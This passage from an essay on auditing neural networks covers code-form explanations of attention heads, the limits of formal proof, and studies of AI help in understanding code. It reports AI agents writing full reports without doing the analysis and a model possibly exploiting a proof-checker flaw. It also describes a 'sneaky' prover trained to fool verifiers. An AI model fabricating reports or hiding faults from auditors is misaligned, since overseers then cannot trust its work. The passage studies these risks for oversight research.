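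The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such method and acknowledges that the company's earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Their output was complicated, so using them took considerable skill. Text is easier to read, and Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A fluent sentence about a model's internal state may be wrong, and overseers cannot check it by running it and comparing the result with the network, as they could with a program.

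Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions the team can test. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own work, and found that most existing methods worked poorly on large models doing long, complicated tasks.

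Both decisions are about where researchers can do the most good soon. They are not evidence that a complete account is impossible, and neither team ran out of people to read its explanations.

Some researchers are more hopeful than before. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field overestimated how tangled networks are. Many researchers had come to believe that a neuron, one of the small units in a feed-forward layer, often responds to several unrelated things because the network has too few neurons to give each thing its own. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for this, but now thinks he and others misread it. He thinks the things a neuron responds to are usually related, like the branches of a tree. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

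In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons' responses have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI put the interpretable share at about 1.7%, using different tools on an older model. He calls the new view a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

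If he is right, the outlook for explaining single components is much better than the attention-head library suggests, but the amount of reading would still grow. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons. At one minute each, they would take a person 27,000 hours, or some 13 years of full-time work. Even if only 2% went unexplained, that would be more than 30,000 neurons. Cammarata wants to run the experiments "at agentic scale", with AI systems rather than people testing the explanations. Human readers would then see a small part of the evidence.

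## Can tests and proofs replace reading?

If software can gather most of the evidence, perhaps auditors don't need to understand the programs at all. A computer can run a program that describes an attention head, put it in the head's place in the network, and check proofs about it, whereas a description in ordinary language is no use until somebody interprets it. Hayes and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer code, which they call "formally verifiable".

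Some programmers make a similar argument about ordinary software. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, writes that people don't fully understand programs written with AI agents, so they need some other assurance that the programs are correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that if the AI writes nonsense, a proof checker will reject it and the AI will have to try again.

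### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) present the most ambitious version in *Provably safe systems*. They think a neural network's advantage is in learning, because gradually adjusting weights can find algorithms that nobody knows how to write. Once the network has found an algorithm, they expect ordinary software to run it just as efficiently.

Under their plan, an AI extracts the algorithm from the network and rewrites it as code. People, with AI assistance, write a formal specification of what the code must and must not do. An AI then searches for a proof that the code meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof. Secure hardware would refuse to run any powerful system that lacked a valid proof.

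Under this plan, AI may write both the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. The auditor doesn't have to understand the code or the proof, or trust the AI. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is quick and simple. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, that has only 300 lines of Python. Reading it would take about an hour at a speed suited to code review.

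In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy demonstration. An automated method analyzed a network that had learned to add and wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing and verifying programs, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the network's training data.

### What a proof checker does

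The "previous word" program from the first section, for example, returns `max(i - 1, 0)` for the word at position `i`. Suppose the specification is that no word may draw on a later one, so `max(i - 1, 0)` must never be greater than `i`. A proof needs three lines and one general rule: if a ≤ c and b ≤ c, then max(a, b) ≤ c.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i − 1 ≤ i | Subtracting 1 never makes a number larger |
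| 2 | 0 ≤ i | Positions start at 0 |
| 3 | max(i − 1, 0) ≤ i | The rule, applied to lines 1 and 2 |

To check line 3, the checker substitutes i − 1 for a, 0 for b and i for c, and confirms that the rule's two conditions are exactly lines 1 and 2. It checks the first two lines the same way, against a list of accepted facts. It does all this by matching symbols, with no information about what a word or an attention head is.

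Suppose someone changes the `0` in the program to a `1`, so that the first word draws on the second. Line 2 would have to become 1 ≤ i. The first position is 0, so no accepted fact supports that line, and the checker rejects the proof.

The proof holds for texts of every length, whereas a test covers only the texts it was run on. But the proof establishes very little about the program. A program that sent every word to the first word would also meet this specification, so the proof doesn't show that the program looks at the previous word. It also shows nothing about the real head.

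Opinions differ on how far to trust the checkers. Kleppmann thinks an invalid proof has virtually no chance of getting past one, because a checker is a small program that people have verified. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that people now discuss whether a language model might have exploited a flaw in the checker for Lean, a popular proof language. Running a proof through several independent checkers would reduce that risk, but even a perfect checker would leave the harder problems unsolved.

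### What an average can hide

Testing a program against its head is easier than proving anything about it. Hayes and colleagues do this automatically for every program in their library, but they report the results as averages. Suppose a program has an IoU of 0.90 on 999 sentences and 0 on one. Its mean score is

(999 × 0.90 + 0) / 1,000 = 0.8991

or 0.899 when rounded. Nobody would notice the difference from 0.900, and the median wouldn't change at all. Yet the one sentence might contain a password, and the head might be helping the model to repeat it.

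Publishing the sentences on which each program does worst, along with its average, would help. Hayes and colleagues' software already finds some of these sentences, because it shows them to Claude before asking for a revision. But this would reveal only the failures that occur in the sample. If a head does something unusual in one sentence in 1,000, a random sample of 100 sentences will miss it about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one example requires about 3,000 sentences, or about three million if the behaviour occurs once in a million sentences.

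A computer can run three million sentences, but the test covers only the kinds of text those sentences contain. Hayes and colleagues took theirs from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Even a large sample of it is unlikely to contain many passwords or chemical formulas.

### Explanations that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested what happens when the inputs change. They trained ordinary two-layer transformers on strings of brackets to predict which type of closing bracket came next. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

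The trained models made no errors on strings from the same source as the training data, and almost none on arrangements of brackets they had never seen. They were right about 75% of the time on strings with deeper nesting.

The researchers then simplified the calculation in the second layer's attention head, as people often do to interpret one. In one version, they kept only the most important dimensions of the lists of numbers that the head compares. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original still worked but the simplified model often went wrong, so an auditor who relied on it would have underestimated how well the network handles new arrangements.

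Another simplification gave all of the head's attention to the highest-scoring bracket, much as the "previous word" program does with the preceding word. It stayed faithful on new arrangements but had the opposite fault on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original model. An auditor relying on it would have slightly overestimated how well the network handled deep nesting.

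Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code, and tested them on more deeply nested Java and on three other programming languages. The simplified models were again less faithful on the unfamiliar code. The gaps were larger for some kinds of prediction than others, and the researchers suggest they may be largest where the model has to use one particular feature precisely. If so, this is a problem for code-form explanations, because code is best at describing precise, rule-like behaviour.

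None of these simplified models was a program, so the evidence applies to programs only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because Hayes and colleagues' programs also come from a head's behaviour on a sample of text. Later evidence comes from actual programs. Three of those that Huang and colleagues extracted matched their networks on short inputs but not on long ones.

Faithfulness on familiar text is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness on unfamiliar text, and researchers need to measure the two separately. Hayes and colleagues' multiple-choice tests used unfamiliar text, but they provide little evidence about the programs, because deleting heads often gave nearly the same scores as replacing them with programs.

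### A proof about the program is not a proof about the network

Suppose a researcher extracts a program from a network that sorts lists, and proves that the program always sorts correctly. Under Huang and colleagues' threshold, the program and the network need to agree on only 90% of inputs, so the network could get one list in ten wrong. The proof would still be valid, because it is about the program. It covers every possible list, but the network's agreement with the program is tested only on a sample.

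Tegmark's demonstration has the same gap. The extracted program can add numbers of any length, but that doesn't show that the network can.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose discarding the network and running the program instead. The two then don't have to agree, as long as the program does the job well enough. A program for addition does, but nothing described so far comes close for language models, since Hayes and colleagues' programs replace only the attention patterns and leave the rest of the network in place. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but objects that it would be uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI.

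The other way is to prove something about the network itself, or about an exact translation of it. Huang and colleagues' unpruned translations are exact if a fixed scaling can replace layer normalisation. No person could read the one with 16 million lines, but its length alone would not necessarily stop a machine from proving something about it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days.

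A network's calculations may not have any neat structure for a proof to use. Tegmark and Omohundro think language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, so they want to extract cleaner code first. But if the code is cleaner because it omits some of what the network does, the proof won't cover the omitted parts.

### Someone has to read the specification

Even a proof about the network would only show that it meets the specification, and the specification may not match what its author meant. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, give the example of a university course database in which only students can take courses. The most common mistake among their own students was to write a rule that no professor can take one.

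One might test the rule on a student who takes a course, which it should allow, and on a professor who takes a course without being a student, which it should forbid. The wrong rule passes both tests, but this database also allows people who are both professors and students, or neither, and the rule fails for them.

| Person taking a course | Requirement | Rule the students wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | Allowed | Allowed |
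| Professor only | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Both | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Neither | Forbidden | Allowed |

Students had submitted between 33 and 312 different wrong rules for each of the 15 requirements in this exercise, with an average of 137. Cunha and Macedo found that GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, was already quite good at writing test cases that expose such mistakes. AI can help with this step, but a person still has to decide what the requirement means. People are not very good at this, judging by the participants in the study by Siu and colleagues, who did little better than chance when asked whether short rules guaranteed a win.

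Mathematics has an advantage here. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. To check that the 13 million lines prove the right thing, a mathematician mainly needs to check that line and the definitions behind it.

Software usually needs a longer specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. If any of those lines is wrong, the proof may be worthless even though the checker accepts it.

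That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, which greatly reduces the amount to read. But at 300 lines an hour, the trusted lines would still take about 87 hours, and they are probably harder to read than ordinary code. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say that as proofs become easier to produce, the main constraint becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so it has an interest in this claim, but the Signal figures are consistent with it.

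Sometimes software can write the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating code from one proof language, Rocq, into another, Lean. The translation only has to preserve the meaning of the original, so the tool can generate the specification from the original code. A similar specification for an explanation written as code would require the program to do whatever the network does. Nobody would have to define good behaviour, but a program that perfectly copied a harmful network would meet the specification.

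### Can anyone specify safety?

Critics of proof-based AI safety mostly raise this last problem. In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, proving what an AI will do in the world would require accurate data about the world's initial state. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of proof have mostly dismissed them.

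Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers to run only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds thinks specifications in biology are far beyond current science. He compares one such demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

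In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points and accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence that they are hard to apply. But he thought past experience was a poor guide, because AI would soon become much better at mathematics and people would face much more powerful adversaries. For self-driving cars, he has suggested that engineers model each level of the system separately and that manufacturers be required to publish safety certificates that a machine can check.

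Tegmark and Omohundro have a more general argument for insisting on proof. If no proof exists that a system is safe, they say, then there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. They base this on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about what follows from a set of formal assumptions, so the argument applies only to a mathematical model of the system. An attacker who uses something the model leaves out, such as the heat a chip gives off, can succeed despite a valid proof.

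Omohundro has been right so far about the mathematics. AI systems can now write proofs on a scale that few people expected in 2024, so the effort that proofs require is a much weaker objection than it was. But Dickson's main point still applies, because a proof about the physical world needs an accurate description of it.

Dickson's objection matters less for a single attention head, which takes in a text and outputs a table of numbers. One can state precisely, for example, that a head must never draw on a later word. The objection matters much more when an auditor has to judge the whole model. Whether an answer about chemicals is dangerous, for instance, depends on chemistry and on what the person asking intends to do.

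### What the proofs for 123 libraries guarantee

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the best example of what proof can now achieve on ordinary software. Anthropic's researchers worked with the company Theorem and had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Keles puts the result at a billion lines of proof. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), which also describes what the proofs cover.

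The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to check for crashes. Claude proved that 239 small test programs built from the libraries will finish normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check. Testing could not establish this because there are far too many possible inputs. Claude also found and patched bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years.

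The guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory. It also assumes that the researchers' model of how the processor and the Linux operating system behave is accurate. It doesn't cover parts of a library that the 239 test programs never use. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof covers the patched code, not the copies people had already installed.

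The proofs also don't show that the libraries give the right answers. A library that decoded every photograph as a black rectangle could meet the specification, as long as it never crashed and passed its own checks. Keles therefore wants people to stop describing software as "formally verified" and to say which properties have been verified. He notes that even the most respected verified systems, which many experts had reviewed, turned out to have bugs.

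The project could cover so many libraries partly because nearly everyone agrees a program shouldn't crash. The researchers could use almost the same specification 239 times, and the existing tests showed where to apply it. Few useful specifications apply to so many attention heads. A rule that no word may draw on a later one would suit every head in GPT-2, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from it about what any of them does.

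### Which of an auditor's tasks can machines take over?

The table takes the auditor's four tasks in turn.

| Task | What testing can do | What proof can do |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output on a new input | Run the network and see | Rule out certain outputs for every input |
| Find faults | Show where the program and the network differ | Show whether the program can break a stated rule |
| Judge whether behaviour is acceptable | Supply examples | Establish properties that someone has decided are important |
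| Foresee the effect of a change | Make the change and measure it on a sample | Show whether the changed program still obeys a stated rule |

Machines can take over most of the first task. If an auditor wants to know what the network does with a particular sentence, running the network is quicker and more reliable than reading a program that imitates it. An engineer can also test a change to the model, such as removing a head, and see what happens without knowing why. In both cases they learn only about the inputs somebody tried, unless they also have a proof.

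A computer can find where each of the 1,664 programs disagrees with the head it describes, without anyone having to say which behaviour is right. It can also find violations of a written rule, but it can't recognise harmful behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. People still have to judge what is acceptable, although they can do so by looking at examples and specifications instead of code.

Reading can still help people choose what to test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, used their price formula to pick the trap apartment. In the counting program that Lee and colleagues audited, the list of possible answers stopped at six, and a reader who noticed this would have known to try seven copies of the same number.

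## Does an AI assistant help people understand code?

An auditor who still has to read some of the programs can ask a language model to explain them. The closest test of whether this helps comes from reverse engineering, where people often work with code that nobody has explained to them. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave two compiled programs to 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. One program imitated a server that takes commands over a network, and the other imitated a store of encrypted files. Each program had 26 functions and a little over 400 lines of source code.

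Each participant worked on both programs, with a language model's help on only one, chosen at random. They read the code in a decompiler and could not run it. On the assisted program, they could click on a function to get a summary, better names or a list of possible security flaws, or type their own questions. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, well behind current ones. Participants used them 1,517 times over 109 hours of work.

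### How much did the participants understand?

Participants had to explain in writing how someone could get at a protected file. Two researchers marked each explanation out of eight, giving a point for each of seven facts about the program and one for a fully correct solution. One fact about the server was that it used the clock to generate a supposedly random key. The markers agreed on 753 of the 768 points they had to decide.

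Explaining a whole program is a harder test than predicting the output of a few lines. But three of the server's seven facts and two of the file store's were names of standard algorithms. A participant could earn those points by copying the names from the language model without knowing how the algorithms work.

The main measure was points scored per minute. Novices averaged about 0.04 without the language model's help and 0.07 with it, an increase of 98% before rounding. Assisted novices did not differ significantly from experts, although groups of 24 are too small to show that the two performed equally well.

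People can double their points per hour without understanding more. Someone who earns three points in an hour on one program and three in half an hour on the other has only become faster. Basque and colleagues don't report how the novices' scores alone changed, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from speed and how much from understanding. Across all sessions, novices averaged 3.1 points out of eight and experts 4.8, so even the experts missed a good deal.

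Assistance barely changed the experts' rate. With it, they got through some standard algorithms, including a common method of encoding data as text, about 2.4 times as fast. But on two functions that the researchers had designed specially for the programs, they took more than three times as long as experts without assistance. They may have used the time they saved to study the unusual code more closely, or the language model may have confused them.

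The language model was also better at naming standard algorithms: 85% of its names were correct, compared with 66% of people's. For the other functions, it got 57% right and people got 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. An assistant might recognise an attention head that looks at the previous word, because researchers have often described such heads, but an auditor needs more help with heads that nobody has described.

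### More names and comments

Experts' sessions averaged 84 names, comments and data types with assistance and 54 without it, while novices' averaged 67 and 41. Participants who wrote more of these themselves tended to score higher, but the number the language model wrote had no significant relationship with the score. This fits the earlier experiment on decompiled code, in which machine-written names did not make readers more accurate overall.

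Basque and colleagues suggest that naming something helps people understand it, because they have to commit to an idea of what it does. The causation could also run the other way, since people who understand more of a program can name more of it. But participants who asked for a summary of a function and then renamed the function themselves tended to earn points faster, which fits the first explanation fairly well. An auditor could easily copy this habit by hiding the docstring, writing a new one, and comparing the two.

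The ten participants with the highest rates asked about each function 1.7 times on average, and the ten with the lowest rates asked 3.4 times. The fastest also tended to ask when they first opened a function. This doesn't show that asking less often helps, because people who are stuck ask more questions.

### A flaw that did not exist

Of the 96 written explanations, 20 contained a false statement about the program, and half of those came from people working without assistance. The language model therefore didn't make errors more common overall. But three participants reported a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets data spill out of the memory reserved for it, after the language model wrongly suggested that the server had one. They spent more than twice the average time on the functions concerned.

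Participants who used the flaw-finding feature more tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.35), but some of them may have turned to it because they were already struggling. The three false reports are better evidence of harm, because the researchers could trace each one to one of the assistant's suggestions. Participants weren't allowed to run the programs, which probably made the harm worse, since a test might have quickly exposed a false alarm.

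### AI agents on the same two programs

A follow-up study, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), gave the same two programs to nine AI agents, which are language models that use tools without a person directing each step. It scored the agents' reports on the seven facts and compared the agents with the earlier participants, whom it ranked by points per minute.

| Who analysed the program | Server (of 7) | File store (of 7) |
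|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The three agents in the table matched the best people and were four to seven times faster. On the server, they took about ten minutes, compared with 75 minutes for the top ten people. The other six agents did worse, and two scored nothing on the server in any of their five attempts. The programs had been public for some time, so Doria and colleagues can't rule out that some models were trained on the source code.

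The agents also rarely reread code. On the server, about 86% of the top people's views of functions were return visits, compared with 8% for the three best agents. The agents jumped around the program and collected nearly all of the code. People have to go back because they can't hold 400 lines in mind, which is one reason an agent's route through a program may be a poor guide for a human reader.

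These results show that an assistant could now do more of an auditor's work. The novices with GPT-4o still did much of the analysis themselves. With a current agent, a novice could hand in a nearly perfect report without opening the program, and would be scored as understanding the program when only the agent's report showed that understanding.

### What people retain when AI does the work

Several experiments have tested people after an AI did some of their work. The participants were writing code, not auditing it, but people can let an AI do the thinking in either task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

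The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17% gap, and was not significantly faster. The gap was smallest on questions about reading code and largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the unassisted developers ran into more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is a large part of an auditor's job, so the gap on those questions is more worrying than the gap on reading code.

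They also watched recordings of the assisted developers and sorted them by how they had used the AI.

| How the developer used the AI | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
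| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own habits, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. Still, the top and fourth rows are worth comparing, because both groups let the AI write the code and differed mainly in whether they then tried to understand it.

Telling people not to use AI may not be enough to make them think for themselves. In the first pilot of this experiment, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. A company that wants people to read a program library independently would have to allow for this.

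In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested how well fifteen graduate students understood existing code. The students added features to a web application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then with it. They passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it, and Copilot halved the time they took to finish the first part of the work. On questions about the application, they scored 7.3 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.9 without it, which was not a significant difference. One student passed all 13 tests but scored only 5 on the questions.

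The students always used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which would be expected to raise their scores, though tiredness could have offset this. After writing some code, students in the higher-scoring half went back to look at code about 11 times in the session, compared with about twice for the lower half. The lower half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher half. Reading an assistant's output is evidently not the same as studying the code, though with 15 students it is hard to say which habits matter.

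The most detailed results come from *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 students built a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the parts included in each question.

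| Question | Correct, agent | Correct, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

The first two rows don't matter to an auditor, because they measure how well people recognise their own code, and an auditor wrote none of it. The third row shows a real loss of understanding. In the fourth, the agent's users predicted the effect of a change as well as the others did, and this is one of an auditor's main tasks. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. Both groups had some AI help, so the experiment can't show how either compares with people working alone.

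Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, and those who accepted them by typing the next request scored 62%. But the students who approved file by file already knew more about web programming. Students understood more when the agent's code was shorter and had fewer comments, which is another reason not to assume that more documentation helps.

Unlike the experts who judged formal rules, these students had a fair idea of how much they understood. Those who rated their understanding higher generally did better on the questions. The agent's users knew that they understood less but still preferred the agent. So auditors may not close a gap in their understanding even when they know about it.

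Oertel and colleagues found that participants caught somewhat fewer planted faults in code they had produced with a language model. But they also cite a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a general pattern in which people perform better with AI, but their unassisted ability afterward is flat or lower, depending on how they interact with the tool. These experiments seem to fit that pattern too. An assistant designed to make people think might do better, but it would probably feel slower than one that just gives the answer.

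### A better verdict without better understanding

Other research uses AI to help people judge whether something is right, which can work even if they understand it no better than before. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained critic models to point out errors in code for human reviewers. They reported that the critics caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but also flagged bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

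The flaw-finding feature in the reverse-engineering experiment did a similar job to OpenAI's critics, but with worse results. It used general models to read decompiled code, whereas OpenAI had trained its critics for the task. A critic for explanations written as code would probably also need specific training, because the faults in these explanations are mostly places where the program and the network disagree, and the code alone may not reveal them.

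OpenAI also tried training models to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, to judge whether the solutions were correct. They told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. They rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it was helpful, and with wrong solutions when it was sneaky. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

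As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for correct answers, it solved more problems but its solutions were harder for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy given up for readable solutions a "legibility tax".

The method needs problems with known answers. Code explanations offer something similar, because a computer can measure how well a program matches the attention head it describes. In principle, researchers could train a model to write programs whose mismatches are easy to spot. But the same training would also produce a sneaky version of the model that is good at hiding mismatches, and anyone who obtained that version could use it to deceive auditors.

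An auditor of a network also wants something slightly different from legibility in this sense. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, which means explaining how a model reached its answer, whether or not the answer is right. A person can check a clear solution to a sum without learning anything about the network that wrote it. Kirchner and colleagues argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. That is reasonable for a sum, but an auditor often has no correct answer to compare with, and wants to know how the network works to predict what it will do next.

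The earlier function, which finds the latest repeat of a word but is named as if it found the first mention, shows the difference. Suppose an assistant tells two auditors that the name is wrong. One accepts this and marks the program as faulty. The other asks for an example, tries "the cat saw the dog and the bird", and sees that for the third "the", the function uses the second "the" instead of the first. Both reach the correct verdict. To find out who understands the program, an examiner would have to take the assistant away and ask about a new sentence, or about a version of the function that stops at the first match.

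Accepting an assistant's verdict is sometimes reasonable. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and the auditor alone is right 67% of the time, an auditor who always agrees with the assistant will make far fewer errors than one working alone. But that auditor will catch none of the assistant's errors.

### Who checks the assistant?

An auditor reads explanations of a model to decide how far to trust it. If the auditor relies on an AI's summary of those explanations, the decision depends on trusting another AI, or perhaps a copy of the same one. The attention-head library already relies on AI at several steps. Claude wrote the programs and their docstrings, and a language model used the docstrings to sort the programs into categories. An AI summary of the categories would add another step, and a mistake at any step could carry over into the next.

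A fluent report is poor evidence that its author did the work. The agents' reports earned no points in 17 attempts on the two reverse-engineering programs. Doria and colleagues found that in 12 of these, the agent made at most two useful requests for information about the program but still wrote a full report. The researchers knew this because they had a record of every request. An auditor who saw only the report would have needed to know the program already to tell that the report was made up.

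One reply is to ask several independent models. A second model, like a second human reader, helps only if it catches faults that the first one missed. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they probably miss some of the same faults. In the prover experiment, wrong solutions that got past the small verifier were also harder for people to detect, which suggests that a mistake subtle enough to get past one checker may well get past another.

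Another reply is that people can check a sample, and the comparison of people and agents relied on this. GPT-5.1 marked 4,410 separate points, and one of the agents it marked was a newer model from the same company. Three people checked 200 of GPT-5.1's decisions, and 94.5% matched their consensus. At that rate, about 240 of the 4,410 decisions would be wrong, which is tolerable for comparing averages but not for approving individual programs.

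Checking a sample of summaries is a good way to estimate how often an assistant is wrong, but a poor way to find rare errors. If an auditor checks 100 summaries from the library of 1,664 programs and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 50 summaries. The auditor also has to read the sampled programs correctly without the assistant's help.

The strongest reply is to ask the assistant for claims that a computer can test. When the second auditor ran the sentence about the cat, the program's output settled the question regardless of whether the assistant was honest or competent. If the three people who reported the imaginary buffer overflow had been able to ask for an input that triggered it and run that input, they would probably have found within minutes that the claim was false.

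Tests are better at refuting an assistant's claims about a program than at confirming them, since one sentence of input can prove that the program's name is wrong but not that it is right for every text. A summary can also mislead by leaving out the one behaviour that matters, even if every claim in it passes its test. An auditor who has never read the program has no particular reason to ask about that behaviour.
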